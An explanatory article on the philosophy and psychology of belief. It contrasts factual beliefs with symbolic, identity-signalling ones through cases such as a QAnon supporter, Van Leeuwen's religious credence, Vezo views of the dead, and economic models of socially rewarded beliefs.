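# Factual and symbolic beliefs: how far belief tracks truth and how far it signals group membership

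## What "belief" means and where the dispute lies

A factual belief is an attitude that represents how things are, responds to evidence and guides action wherever it is relevant. The belief that the milk has run out is normally factual. A symbolic belief is a belief, or something like one, whose main function is to express a person's identity or loyalty to a group. Many philosophers and psychologists think that a good number of religious, political and conspiratorial beliefs are symbolic, but they disagree about how many are and whether symbolic beliefs are really beliefs.

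Westra (2023), in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, compares two cases. One comes from a test that psychologists give to young children, in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she looks in the basket. Most children can predict this from about four and a half, which shows they understand that a person can act on a false belief.

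George is a real supporter of QAnon, the online conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret war against a ring of Satanic paedophiles among leading Democrats. Jordan Klepper interviewed him for the satirical programme *The Daily Show* in a segment that appeared in October 2021, nine months after Joe Biden took office. George said he was "150,000 percent" sure that Trump had never left the presidency. He said Trump was flying around on Air Force One and running both the government and the military. When Klepper asked whether Trump was then to blame for what had happened in Afghanistan, George said no, and when pressed, he began to say that the matter was beyond him. Crockford (2021) reported in *The Power of Belief in Conspiracy Theories* that other QAnon followers similarly regarded Trump as the "true" president. That phrase may mean merely that Trump was the rightful president,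 whereas George said that Trump was still doing the job.

Both beliefs are false, so accuracy does not distinguish them, but how they respond to evidence might. Sally will change her mind as soon as she sees the marble in the box. Westra doubts that George would change his mind even if he inspected Air Force One at Andrews Air Force Base, and imagines him deciding that the plane was a fake. This is Westra's guess, and nobody has tested it.

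The two also differ in how they affect behavior. Sally never mentions her marble, but we know what she believes from where she looks for it. We know what George believes only because he said it in an interview, and when Klepper drew an obvious consequence from it, George would not accept it. A convinced believer could have found some explanation, such as that the withdrawal from Afghanistan was part of a secret plan, but George offered none.

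The two cases also differ in how other people would have reacted if Sally or George had acted otherwise. If Sally had gone straight to the box, an onlooker would have concluded that she must have known about the move. If George had admitted to Klepper that Biden was president, Westra expects that his fellow believers would have accused him of disloyalty and might have dropped him. Nobody would have accused Sally of disloyalty. Westra bases his own theory on this contrast, arguing that people use two concepts of belief when they keep track of one another, whatever the underlying mental states turn out to be.

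Westra points out that any content can take on a symbolic role, so a belief's subject, whether marbles or politics, doesn't determine whether it is factual or symbolic. Who won more votes in an American election used to be a plain matter of fact. After 2020 it became a test of loyalty among Republicans, and the party drove out politicians who failed it. A symbolic belief can also be true, and Westra's examples include the "Science is Real" lawn signs of progressive American households.

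### The standard picture

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. They usually mean the attitude we have when we take something to be the case (*Belief*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). A belief in this sense need not involve doubt or reflection, so nearly everyone believes that they have a head, even though hardly anyone thinks about it.

"Attitude" is a technical word here. In "she believes that it will rain", the content is "it will rain", and believing is one attitude a person can take to that content. Hoping, fearing, doubting and imagining are others. Part of the dispute about George is whether he differs from Sally only in the content of what he believes or also in his attitude to it.

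On the most common view, an attitude is a belief because of its role in the mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into what typically produces the attitude, how it interacts with other mental states, and what it leads the person to do. Evidence typically produces beliefs. People then reason from them and act in ways that would get them what they want if the beliefs were true. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, called beliefs the maps by which we steer, and almost everyone in this debate borrows the phrase. Levy (2024), in *Believing in Shmeliefs*, draws two requirements from it. A genuine belief changes in response to evidence, and it causes behaviour when the person notices that its content is relevant.

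Both requirements are looser than they look. A belief produces action only together with a desire. Someone who thinks there is beer in the fridge will walk over to it if she wants a beer, but not otherwise. Some beliefs hardly ever become relevant, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of an American who never travels and believes there is at least one church in Nice. George's belief may be more like that one than it first appears, since who is president makes little difference to what most people do on an ordinary day. So inaction is evidence that a person lacks a belief only when that belief, together with what the person wants, would clearly lead to action.

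The other requirement is evidence-sensitivity, the tendency of a belief to change when evidence for or against it appears. Levy's *Belief and the failure to act or infer* describes someone whose acquaintance cannot find work and says that the economy is in dire shape. The listener may sympathise but still believe that unemployment is low, because economists' figures cover the whole country rather than one person's job search. The listener's belief is sensitive to evidence even though this argument did not change it. To call George's belief insensitive, we would need to know what he counts as evidence and whom he trusts to supply it.

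Philosophers also disagree about what a belief consists of. Representationalists think that a believer has something stored in the mind, such as a sentence or a map, that represents the fact. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, speak and react as if it were true. The difference matters for George because a person can have some of these dispositions without the others. Someone might be ready to assert that Trump is president but not to plan around it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a dispositionalist view, allows for such in-between cases, so on his view there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether George believes it.

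### Function and cause

The cause of a belief is whatever brought it about, such as a glance into the basket or a friend's remark. Its function is what it does that explains why people have or keep beliefs of that kind. To explain how a physical system can represent anything, the philosopher Fred Dretske used the example of a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to it. The function of the magnets is to point towards safer water. If someone holds a bar magnet over the tank, it will cause them to point the wrong way, but their function will not change.

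On the standard picture, the function of beliefs is to track how things are, even when something misleading makes a particular belief false, as Anne's trick did with Sally's. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser thinks that some beliefs function mainly as signals. A signal is an observable act or trait that informs others about a quality because people who lack that quality are less likely to show the signal. When George says that Trump is still president, he informs his listeners that he is loyal to Trump, because people who are not loyal to Trump very rarely say this. In *Thoughts for Sale*, a Cardiff University blog essay, Funkhouser compares such beliefs to a red traffic light, which exists purely to communicate. George need not intend to signal his loyalty. Funkhouser holds that a belief can get a signalling function from evolution, culture or a person's own learning.

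An observer can infer something about a person from almost any belief that is more common in one group than in another. Someone who knows this week's price of cattle feed is probably a farmer, but farmers don't learn the price in order to look like farmers. George's belief has a signalling function only if he has it, or keeps it, because of what other people will infer from it. Showing that it reveals his politics is not enough.

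### Three questions about George

Arguments about people like George tend not to separate three questions. Does he hold the view he states? If so, why? And is his mental attitude toward it the same type as Sally's belief about her marble?

The first is about the gap between a stated belief, which is what a person says they believe, and what is in their head. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason never to say so. People also state beliefs they do not have, and Levy lists several reasons: they want to show which side they are on, it amuses them, or they are mistaken about their own minds. Because of the last reason, even an honest person can state a belief they do not have. Levy thinks that some QAnon followers are true believers, some are trolls, and others began by playing along with an exciting story and forgot they were playing. His word for an imagining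 that a person has mistaken for a belief is "shmelief."

Westra, following the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, separates two things that people mean by a strong belief. One is confidence, or how sure a person is that the belief is true. The other is identity centrality, or how important the belief is to their sense of who they are. Westra's belief that Toronto is in Canada, for example, is high in confidence but low in identity centrality. George's 150,000 percent sounds like a measure of confidence, but it may reflect how much the claim matters to him.

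Now suppose that George does hold the belief. His closest friends are all QAnon followers, who are friendlier to him when he agrees with them than when he has doubts. He reads what they recommend and stops reading what annoys them, and after some months he really does think that Trump is president. He would be astonished to see Biden walk down the steps of Air Force One. This George is sincere, and his attitude is of the same kind as Sally's, but he has it because it brings him social rewards. He would not know that this was the reason. Daniel Williams writes in Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022) that it never feels to anyone as if social incentives had influenced their beliefs.

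The answers to these questions can vary independently, as changing one detail of George's case at a time shows. If George had no friends who cared about politics, and believed simply because he took the anonymous "Q" for the military insider Q claims to be, he would be just as sincere and have the same attitude, but for a different reason. If he had his friends but felt little surprise or need to reconsider when he saw Biden on the steps, he would still get the social reward, but it would be much less clear that he had the attitude Sally has. If he was only teasing Klepper, the second question becomes why he said it, and the third no longer arises.

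The published theories divide along the same lines. Levy distinguishes signalling theories on which the signal is a genuine belief from those on which it is some other state. Loyalty explains why George has the attitude on both kinds of theory, but they differ on whether the attitude is a belief. If it is a genuine belief that serves loyalty, it should resist evidence, but there is no special reason to expect George not to act on it. If it is some other state, he might well both resist evidence against it and fail to act on it.

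On the third question, Westra calls those who see two kinds of attitude "splitters" and those who see one "lumpers". Lumpers have to explain why some beliefs resist evidence. Some deny that a belief must respond to evidence to be a belief. Others, the Open Encyclopedia reports, think George's belief could respond to evidence but something else, such as the need to protect his self-image, prevents it.

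### Four positions

Van Leeuwen, a splitter, holds that George and Sally have different attitudes. He calls the identity-expressing kind "religious credence", where "credence" does not mean a degree of confidence. He is mainly answering the third question.

Williams and Funkhouser treat belief as a single kind of attitude and argue that social rewards and punishments bias it. Williams's *Socially adaptive belief* attributes this bias to unconscious expectations of how other people will react. Both are mainly answering the second question, why people hold the beliefs they do.

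A more deflationary position, which answers the first question, is that many people do not believe the odd things they profess and are instead joking, cheering for their side or absorbed in a fantasy.

The remaining position is that most stated beliefs are sincere, ordinary beliefs, and that they differ because people trust different sources. It too is mainly about why people believe what they do, and it competes directly with the explanation that they believe for social rewards.

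A person can hold different positions about different cases. Levy defends the last two together, for different beliefs and different believers. He also agrees on much with the psychologist Joseph Sommer, whose *In the Mind or in the World?* (2026) argues against the splitters. Sommer attributes the apparent difference between kinds of belief to where the evidence is. Sally can look in the box, while the evidence about who runs a government is scattered and mostly out of George's reach. Levy replies that trust in other people's testimony explains more of the difference.

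The positions differ on what would make George stop professing the belief. If he does not hold it, he should drop it quickly once he faces a penalty for a wrong answer. If he holds it on trust, he should drop it when the sources he relies on do. If social reward sustains it, it should weaken when his friends change their minds. But George's friends are probably also his sources, so finding that he follows his group would not show whether he wants its approval or believes what it tells him.

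The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses "alief" to mean an automatic, habitual bundle of representation, feeling and impulse to act, which can conflict with what a person believes. Alief can also make people's actions differ from their words, but it is distinct from the cases above. A filmgoer whose heart races at the zombies on screen knows that they cannot reach her, and she would react the same way in an empty cinema, where there is no group to impress.

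## The view that factual and symbolic beliefs are different attitudes

The psychologist Robert Abelson anticipated the view that factual and symbolic beliefs are different attitudes. In *Beliefs Are Like Possessions* (1986), he distinguished testable beliefs from distal ones. People can check a testable belief in ordinary life, such as the belief that a shop is open. A distal belief is about something out of reach, such as God or the causes of a faraway war. Abelson noticed that people talk about beliefs as they talk about property, saying that they acquire, hold, cling to and lose them. Someone may value a distal belief much as she values a good armchair, because it suits her and her friends admire it, and daily life will never show her that it is false.

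Abelson's distinction is between subject matters, so it does not yet separate two attitudes. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber came closer in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (1997). An intuitive belief comes from perception, or from inferences a person makes without noticing, and she treats it as plain information about the world. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that gives the person a reason to accept it. Suppose a teacher tells a girl that space is curved. She stores something like "my teacher says that space is curved, and my teacher knows about these things". She can repeat the sentence, defend it and write it in an exam. But she only half understands it, so she cannot work out what it implies for her walk to school, and nothing she sees on the walk can count against it. The surrounding belief keeps the idea apart from the rest of her thinking,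 like a pair of quotation marks. A Catholic can hold the doctrine of the Trinity in the same way, on the word of the Church.

This explains how people can sincerely believe something and do nothing with it, but it does not fit George very well. He knows what a president is, so half-understanding cannot explain why he didn't blame Trump for Afghanistan. And the girl's belief about the shape of space does not involve any loyalty.

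### Four marks of factual belief

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, makes the fullest case for two attitudes. He compares "belief" to "jade", a word that turned out to cover two different minerals. Factual belief is the matter-of-fact attitude people take to most of what they think they know, while religious credence is reverent. The 2014 paper lists three distinguishing features of factual belief, and his 2023 book lists four. According to Eric Schwitzgebel's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, factual belief is involuntary, is vulnerable to evidence, influences action in every setting, and governs other attitudes.

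Factual belief is involuntary. Someone who looks in the fridge and sees beer cannot help believing that there is beer in it. Religious credence is voluntary, at least in that people have some choice about taking it up. When Van Leeuwen asked a recent convert to Christianity why he had adopted his beliefs, the man said, "I wanted that as part of my life." Believers also add to doctrine more freely than evidence would allow. In a 1741 sermon, the New England preacher Jonathan Edwards said that God was angrier with many living people, probably including some of his listeners, than with many of those already in hell. Nothing in the Bible implies this. Someone who believes that there are almonds in his cupboard does not then decide that there are cashews too. Still, the religious cases are less clear than the fridge example, because the convert may have wanted to believe and then found reasons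 that persuaded him, and Edwards may have thought that he was only explaining what scripture meant.

Factual belief is also not compartmentalized, meaning it guides action in every setting where its content matters. The psychologists Golomb and Kuersten had adults play picnic with children, using Playdough as cookies. The children were surprised when an adult took a real bite, which shows that they had known it was Playdough throughout the game. Imagining a cookie guides behaviour only while the game lasts. In Van Leeuwen's view, religious credence likewise stops guiding behaviour outside its own setting, even when its content is relevant.

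Van Leeuwen's best evidence for this is how people behave. In *The Factual Belief Fallacy*, he cites Cheryl Townsend Gilkes, who studied Black American churches where worshippers shout and seem to lose control of their bodies to the Holy Spirit. In every service she had seen, each person's episode was over before the final hymn and recessional ended. He also cites a field experiment by Erik Duhaime, who offered Muslim shopkeepers in Marrakech three options: 20 dirhams (about $2.20) for themselves, 10 for themselves and 30 for charity, or nothing for themselves and 60 for charity. Every shopkeeper who chose within about 20 minutes of hearing the call to prayer chose the third option, compared with only half of those who chose at other times.

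Van Leeuwen uses the term "cognitive governance" for the way factual beliefs supply the background for reasoning with other attitudes. If you imagine Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat, you will probably imagine it sinking, because you believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. Other attitudes do not govern factual beliefs in this way. For example, imagining the statue in the sea does not make you believe that it is there.

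Religious credence seems to govern people's inferences much less than factual belief does. Barrett and Keil gave people stories in which God helps several people, without specifying whether he helps them all at once or in turn. Van Leeuwen describes the listeners' religions as teaching that God is everywhere and can do anything, yet the listeners tended to recall God finishing with one person before turning to the next. The Itza' Maya profess that some humans turn into animals, but they do not worry that the pork they eat might be a neighbour.

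Van Leeuwen's most striking example is Marcus Ross, who thought that the Earth was less than 10,000 years old and earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Van Leeuwen concludes that Ross's Baptist credences did not govern his scientific hypotheses. But Ross may have factually believed in a young Earth and accepted the geologists' dates only to write the dissertation, as a lawyer accepts a premise for the sake of argument.

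The remaining mark of a factual belief is evidential vulnerability, which means that contrary evidence tends to remove the belief whether the person likes it or not. In 1999 many people believed that computers would malfunction on New Year's Day because of the way they stored dates. Hardly anything happened, and the belief disappeared. By contrast, when the date predicted by a doomsday cult passes, its members often become more committed. Sauvayre, who studied people leaving cults, found that in 71% of cases a conflict of values brought on the last stage of doubt, as when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally.

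That figure is weaker support than it looks, because a member who believed things on the guru's word loses a reason to believe them once he thinks the guru is a bad man. Van Leeuwen answers that followers do not treat the guru as an expert. A church may fire its pastor for an affair, but a company is unlikely to fire a computer consultant for one. He calls the pastor a special authority, whose standing rests on his character and on a role the community gave him. The difference is real, but it does not show that followers never treat a special authority's honesty as evidence.

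Some religious beliefs appear to give way to facts. A splinter group in Papua New Guinea performed elaborate rituals to bring back its ancestors and disbanded when the ancestors did not come, though hunger may also have contributed. Van Leeuwen replies that religious beliefs exposed to evidence tend to die out, which is why the surviving ones resist it. This is plausible, but someone who thinks factual and religious beliefs are the same attitude can say the same. If only doctrines that are hard to check survive, they may survive because of what they are about rather than how people hold them.

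### Make-believe and membership

A child who pretends that a couch is a spaceship steers it through space but also avoids bumping into its arms. She is using two maps at once, one of the game and one of the living room. Van Leeuwen thinks that a Catholic taking communion does something similar when he treats the wafer as the body of Christ while noticing its texture as a wafer. On this view, the religious map adds to the factual one without replacing it, and a conflict between them need not make him irrational, any more than it does the child.

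Calling this make-believe suggests that believers are faking, which Van Leeuwen denies. An atheist minister who keeps his job by acting the part knows that he is pretending, but Van Leeuwen says in *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics* that ordinary believers typically do not realize that their credences differ from their factual beliefs. They also feel that acting on a credence is good or right, which nobody feels about pretending to steer a couch.

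In *Religion as Make-Believe*, Van Leeuwen explains credence by what it does for a group. Anyone who opens the fridge will agree on whether there is beer in it, so agreeing does not mark a person as a member of any group. A doctrine that the evidence does not compel everyone to accept can separate members from outsiders, but only if members keep professing it when the evidence is against them. Van Leeuwen concludes that resistance to evidence, which would be a fault in a factual belief, is useful in a credence.

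A sincere belief that serves loyalty would also resist evidence, so the case for a separate attitude depends most on evidence that symbolic beliefs guide behavior only in some settings and have little influence on what else people infer.

Van Leeuwen's account also applies outside religion. "Anything can be sacralized," he writes, and he thinks this has happened to climate change, a question of fact that became a marker of political identity. His earlier example was the claim that Mao's policies did not cause famine. A student in Cleveland who has misread his history book may factually believe it, while a committed Maoist may have a religious credence in the same claim. The theory would explain why George claimed total certainty that Trump was president but would not reason from it. However, he would have behaved in much the same way if he had run out of answers on camera.

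### What the Vezo say about the dead

The Vezo live on the west coast of Madagascar, and ancestors play a large part in their rituals. In *Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar*, Astuti and Harris (2008) asked them what happens when a person dies. In the first of two studies, they interviewed children aged 8 to 17 and adults aged 19 to 71. Some heard about a death in a story focused on the corpse, and others in a story focused on the ancestral practices associated with the afterlife. The interviewers then asked whether various bodily and mental processes, such as seeing and thinking, continued after death.

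Astuti and Harris found that participants of all these ages said death ends most bodily and mental processes. Participants also said, particularly after the story about ancestral practices, that certain mental processes continue. Astuti and Harris conclude that the Vezo believe in the ancestors when they have tombs to build, dreams to interpret or illnesses to explain, but think of death as annihilation in other contexts. Harris and Giménez had earlier found a similar effect of context among Spanish children.

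On Van Leeuwen's reading, the Vezo factually believe that the ancestor is a lifeless corpse and have a religious credence that the ancestor can see. He argues that a theorist who recognized only one attitude would have to give them the very odd belief that the dead can see only during rituals. He adds that the factual belief stays active during the ritual, while the credence does not stay active outside it. People at a funeral, for example, still carry the body because they know that it will not walk.

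But a simpler explanation involves only one attitude. Vezo people distinguish the body, which rots, from a spirit that remains. A story about a corpse may lead them to answer about the body, and a story about ancestral practices may lead them to answer about the spirit. Both answers could then express ordinary beliefs that do not conflict. Different people also heard the two stories, so the study found a difference in averages but did not observe anyone switching views. It also recorded only what people said in an interview, which may differ from how they act.

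In later experiments, Bek and Lock found that people expressed less belief in an afterlife when prompted to think about biology, while an emotional prompt made no difference compared with no prompt. This suggests that some people believe in an afterlife by default and that thinking about biology suppresses the belief. Van Leeuwen points out that the emotional prompt was not religious, so it did not test whether a religious setting switches the belief on, but he accepts that the claim needs fine-tuning.

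### Are ordinary beliefs any different?

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne argued in *Disbelief in Belief* (2016) that the supposed marks of credence are common in secular life. People believe that the country is in recession, or that quantum mechanics is true, with little idea of what this means, and they leave the details to economists and physicists, just as Catholics leave the Trinity to theologians. If the secular beliefs are factual, Boudry and Coyne see no reason to deny that the Catholic belief is too.

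Van Leeuwen replies that they have picked the wrong comparison, because a layperson's vague acceptance of quantum mechanics is not a factual belief in his sense either. He is contrasting symbolic beliefs with beliefs so obvious that people forget they have them, such as that birds have feathers or that one has not had a raise in four years. These examples show that factual beliefs exist, but if half-understood science is not factual belief, much of the contrast is between simple things that people can see for themselves and complicated things that they cannot. That is close to Abelson's distinction between testable and distal beliefs, and to Sommer's view that what differs is where the evidence is. To show a difference in attitude, researchers would have to compare a religious or political belief with a secular one that is equally remote and equally hard to understand.

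Neil Levy made a related point in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017). Adults who have studied mechanics at college often fall back on folk physics when they predict how an object will move. They use what they learned in one setting but not in another where it is just as relevant, and nobody concludes that it was make-believe. Van Leeuwen answers that people stop using Newton's laws because the laws are unintuitive and therefore hard to apply, whereas they stop using the idea that God approves of charity even though it is easy to apply. He thinks the student is making a mistake, while the worshipper who calms down before the end of the service is using a credence correctly, just as an actress is right to stop being Lady Macbeth when she leaves the stage.

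The timing in Gilkes's churches supports the view that factual and symbolic beliefs are different attitudes, since forgetting would not follow such a regular schedule. The Marrakech result is weaker support because a call to prayer could work as a reminder, and people also act on ordinary beliefs more when something has just reminded them. For example, a man who believes he ought to phone his mother is more likely to do it after seeing her photograph.

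It is difficult to test whether a setting reminds people of their faith or activates it, because Van Leeuwen holds that questioning people about their faith also activates it. He compares this to opening a refrigerator to find out whether the light is always on. Boudry and Coyne objected that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. Van Leeuwen says the theory predicts that researchers who keep looking will find situations where a credence is relevant but does not guide people's behavior, especially their nonverbal behavior. If they persistently failed to find any, he would be wrong. But people sometimes fail to act on beliefs of any kind, so a few such situations would not be enough to support the theory. A more useful test would be whether religious beliefs fail to guide behavior more often than secular beliefs held with the same confidence.

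Confidence matters because much of the evidence for two maps also fits a single map with doubts. In an example from the 2023 book, a member of the Vineyard, an evangelical movement, described a shock from a coffeemaker as a demonic attack but also repaired the coffeemaker. Schwitzgebel observes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that someone who was 75% sure about the demon would be sensible to do both. He also asks why, if credence and belief are separate attitudes, people feel pressure to reconcile them, when they feel no such pressure in believing that the Earth is old while imagining that it is young. He conjectures that most people who say they believe in a young Earth will reject the geology, and that most who accept the geology will read Genesis as a metaphor, which he thinks researchers could test. If he is right, most believers have one map and are trying to keep it consistent.

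Cavallarin and Van Eyghen (2025), in *Religious credences as hinges*, a commentary in the journal *Zygon*, accept much of Van Leeuwen's description but think it applies to core convictions of every sort. They call these convictions "hinges", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for certainties on which a person's other thinking depends, such as that there is an external world. Evidence doesn't overturn a hinge, because the hinge helps determine what counts as evidence. "God exists" may be a hinge for one person and "only matter exists" for another.

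Van Leeuwen grants that God's existence may be a hinge for some people. He replies that a hinge is something a person has no framework for doubting, and most believers can easily doubt that Jonah lived for three days inside a whale. Many of them also doubt God's existence and find the doubt hard to shake. This is a good answer about hinges, but it also makes Schwitzgebel's explanation more attractive, since people who struggle with doubt are behaving as if they had a belief they were unsure of.

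Szocik rejects the theory outright, arguing that religious and factual beliefs differ in content, not in attitude. Van Leeuwen replies that content does not settle attitude, so two people who both say they believe that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, saw an angel may have different attitudes to the idea. He does not claim that every religious belief is a credence. He thinks that many religious people, and probably most, have two maps, but Schwitzgebel notes that the book offers no systematic evidence of the proportion.

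### Fanatics and martyrs

People who die for a doctrine seem to believe it in the fullest sense. Boudry and Coyne point to the September 11 hijackers, who shaved and put on flower water before the attacks because they expected to enter paradise. They consider such conviction central to religion.

Van Leeuwen answers with a rough calculation. There were about 1.6 billion Muslims, and in a range of countries at least half of those surveyed said that the Qur'an should be read literally. If half of all Muslims think so, and half of those are men, that makes 400 million men. If only 5% of them believed in the martyr's reward as the hijackers did, that would be 20 million men. Yet there were 545 suicide attacks worldwide in 2014, the worst year on record.

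We can conclude from the numbers that hardly anyone shares the hijackers' whole state of mind, but not that the other men lack factual beliefs about paradise. A man can be sure that martyrs go there and also think that killing civilians is murder, or want to see his children grow up.

Van Leeuwen puts the hijackers in a separate category, extremist credence, which resists evidence as religious credence does but guides action in every setting and governs the person's other thoughts. He doubts that anyone has it in a pure form. Martyrs therefore fall outside his theory of ordinary religious credence and do not refute it. He also uses an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to claim that the objection supports his view. Threatened with death, most people would readily deny that leaves grow on plants, so a belief that someone would die sooner than deny must be of a different sort. But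 people have also refused to deny plain facts when the denial would have betrayed a friend. Their refusal shows how much a public denial would matter to them, but not what attitude they have to the fact.

If, as the extra category implies, a belief can be immune to evidence and still govern a whole life, then the features of credence do not always occur together. Van Leeuwen allows for this, and describes factual belief and religious credence as two clusters with some cases in between. But it means that nobody can tell from a person's resistance to evidence whether he will confine his belief to church or the rally, or act on it like the man who took a rifle to a Washington pizzeria to rescue captives who existed only in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory.

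## The view that social rewards shape what people sincerely believe

Several economists, psychologists and philosophers explain symbolic beliefs without assuming a second kind of attitude. They think George's belief is as real as Sally's, but that social rewards have influenced it.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* (1997), compared beliefs to clothes, which keep the wearer warm and dry but also show other people her profession, wealth and group memberships. People in the Arctic dress mainly for the cold, but people in a mild climate can dress more for show. Beliefs likewise guide people's choices and affect how others see them. A fan who thinks the local team will do well shows her attachment to the town, and someone who thinks UFOs are bunk may come across as scientifically educated. Hanson expected accuracy to matter most where mistakes hurt the believer and few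 people are watching, as in military missions and engineering projects. He expected the impression a belief makes to matter more in large elections and abstract questions of religion or science.

### The price of being wrong

Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, wanted to explain why people hold systematically biased beliefs about politics and religion with great confidence. Economists had already explained why voters know so little with the theory of rational ignorance, in which studying policy is a poor use of a voter's time because one vote hardly ever decides an election. But people who know little about a subject should be unsure about it, and their mistakes should fall in all directions. Caplan proposed treating irrationality as a good that people consume because they like having certain beliefs, whatever the evidence. They consume a lot of it in politics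 and religion because their mistakes there have almost no consequences for them.

A voter might think that a tariff would make her richer when it would really cost her $1,000 a year. If she ran a shop and misjudged a supplier that badly, she would lose the whole $1,000. But her mistake about the tariff affects the result only if she casts the deciding vote. If the chance of that is one in ten million, the mistake costs her on average a hundredth of a cent a year. Unless her vote is decisive, she will pay the $1,000 if the tariff passes, even if she understands the economics and votes against it.

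Now suppose that all her friends support the tariff. *Crony Beliefs* (2016), from Kevin Simler's blog Melting Asphalt, retells a story about a man at a picnic who began to argue that minimum wage laws can do harm. The other picnickers edged away from him on the blanket. If the voter would pay even a dollar to avoid that treatment, being right about the tariff costs her ten thousand times as much as a year of being wrong. When millions of voters face the same incentive, the tariff may well pass and cost them all money.

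According to a review of Caplan's book from the Independent Institute, though, the voter's reward is the comfort of a worldview that makes him feel good about himself, which does not depend on other people's approval. Hanson and Simler put more weight on other people's reactions. So does Williams, who argues in his Cardiff University essay that philosophers and psychologists have paid too much attention to how self-deception protects the ego. On these accounts, someone who loses his audience should keep a belief he held for comfort, but a belief he held for approval should weaken.

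Beliefs that serve a group can sometimes harm the person who holds them. In *Thoughts for Sale*, his essay for Cardiff University, Funkhouser describes a person whose doubts about Covid please his friends but also lead him to refuse the vaccine. Funkhouser says that the harm from departing from the truth should not exceed the social benefit. If this person's doubts put him in hospital, he has suffered serious harm in exchange for his friends' approval. He may have misjudged the risk, but if many people misjudge risks to their own health in this way, the fact that errors often do little harm only partly explains why people hold such beliefs.

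### How a rewarded belief survives

Simler compares beliefs to employees. In his example, Acme is a property company in a town where the council expects firms to hire its members' friends and relatives. Acme hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, who is terrible at his job. The company gets its building permits, so the boss overlooks Robert's mistakes and works overtime to make up for them. Simler calls a belief a "merit belief" if it is useful mainly for choosing actions and a "crony belief" if it is useful mainly for the impression it makes. A crony belief can still be true, just as someone hired for his connections can be good at his job.

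Simler's analogy goes further than Hanson's by describing what happens after someone acquires the belief. Robert keeps his job only if his boss protects him from the usual reviews, and Simler expects people to protect their crony beliefs from criticism in the same way. A father who thinks his daughter's soccer game starts at six is grateful to the neighbour who tells him it starts at five, but people are seldom grateful for being corrected about gun control. Simler thinks strong emotions, such as pride in a belief or anger at a challenge to it, are the best sign of a crony belief. He also lists an urge to advertise the belief and a reluctance to bet on it. But anger is a poor guide on its own, because a man wrongly accused of theft will be angry too, though his belief in his innocence is an ordinary factual one.

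Simler then accuses his readers of having a crony belief about climate change, whichever side they are on. Hardly anyone can act on their belief in a way that benefits them personally only if the belief is true. His exceptions are people like a Florida homeowner who moves inland to avoid floods, or a fund manager who bets on future weather. For everyone else, he argues, the only incentives come from other people.

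This goes too far. Most people's beliefs about dinosaurs have no practical benefit either, but nobody shuns them for being wrong about the Jurassic, and they believe roughly what they read in books as children. When being wrong does the believer little harm, social pressure can easily distort a belief, but that doesn't mean there was any pressure. Simler himself warns that outsiders can never be certain why someone adopted a belief, because there are too many possible audiences and too many ways of impressing them.

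The legal scholar Dan Kahan describes how people might protect a belief while feeling that they are being reasonable. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), he uses "identity-protective cognition" to mean a tendency to accept or dismiss evidence selectively, in line with the beliefs that prevail in one's group. It is a form of motivated reasoning, or reasoning bent towards a conclusion the reasoner wants. Suppose a woman whose friends all oppose gun control reads two studies, one that supports their view and one that challenges it. She accepts the first and, without ever deciding to ignore the evidence, looks for flaws in the second. She finds some, because most studies have flaws.

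Kahan expects people who reason well to do this more than others, because they are better at finding flaws, and his experiments on numeracy and cognitive reflection test this. Kahan (2013) says in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* that processing information this way helps people hold beliefs that signify loyalty to groups they care about. He considers it rational for individuals because, like the voter's mistake about the tariff, it does them little harm.

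Williams divides socially adaptive beliefs into those that people benefit from spreading and those that signal their traits or allegiances. A man who overrates his own abilities, or thinks that his country's enemies deserve whatever they get, gains if other people come to agree with him. His belief works as propaganda. It would be just as useful if everybody already shared it, whereas a belief that signals loyalty has to distinguish the believer from other people.

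### What an absurd claim tells a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a claim can reveal about the person who makes it. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds of membership after hearing the claim = odds before × (share of members who assert it ÷ share of outsiders who assert it)

Suppose 60% of a group's members assert some absurd claim and only 1% of outsiders do. Members are then 60 times as likely as outsiders to assert it, so hearing a stranger assert it should multiply the odds that he is a member by 60. If the odds were 1 to 4 beforehand (a 20% chance), they become 60 to 4, or 15 to 1 (about a 94% chance).

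Now suppose he says something that 95% of members and 90% of outsiders would assert. The odds that he is a member go up by a factor of about 1.06, so the probability rises from 20% to about 21%. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby makes this point in *Coalitional Instincts*, an essay for the website Edge. He argues that to earn membership, a person has to show that he supports the group more than its rivals, and that practical truths are generally useless for that.

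Silence is evidence too. If the absurd claim comes up and the stranger says nothing, the listener should multiply the odds that he is a member by 40/99, since 40% of members and 99% of outsiders don't assert it. The chance that he is a member then falls from 20% to about 9%. So a member can lose some trust by staying quiet, even if nobody sets out to punish him.

The claim is informative mainly because so few outsiders make it. If 20% of them did, hearing it would only triple the odds of membership, raising the chance to 43%. But anyone can make the claim, and outsiders have a reason to start if it wins them friends. The usual answer is that signals stay reliable when sending them requires some sacrifice. More exactly, the benefit of sending the signal has to outweigh the sacrifice for people who have the quality it indicates, but not for people who lack it.

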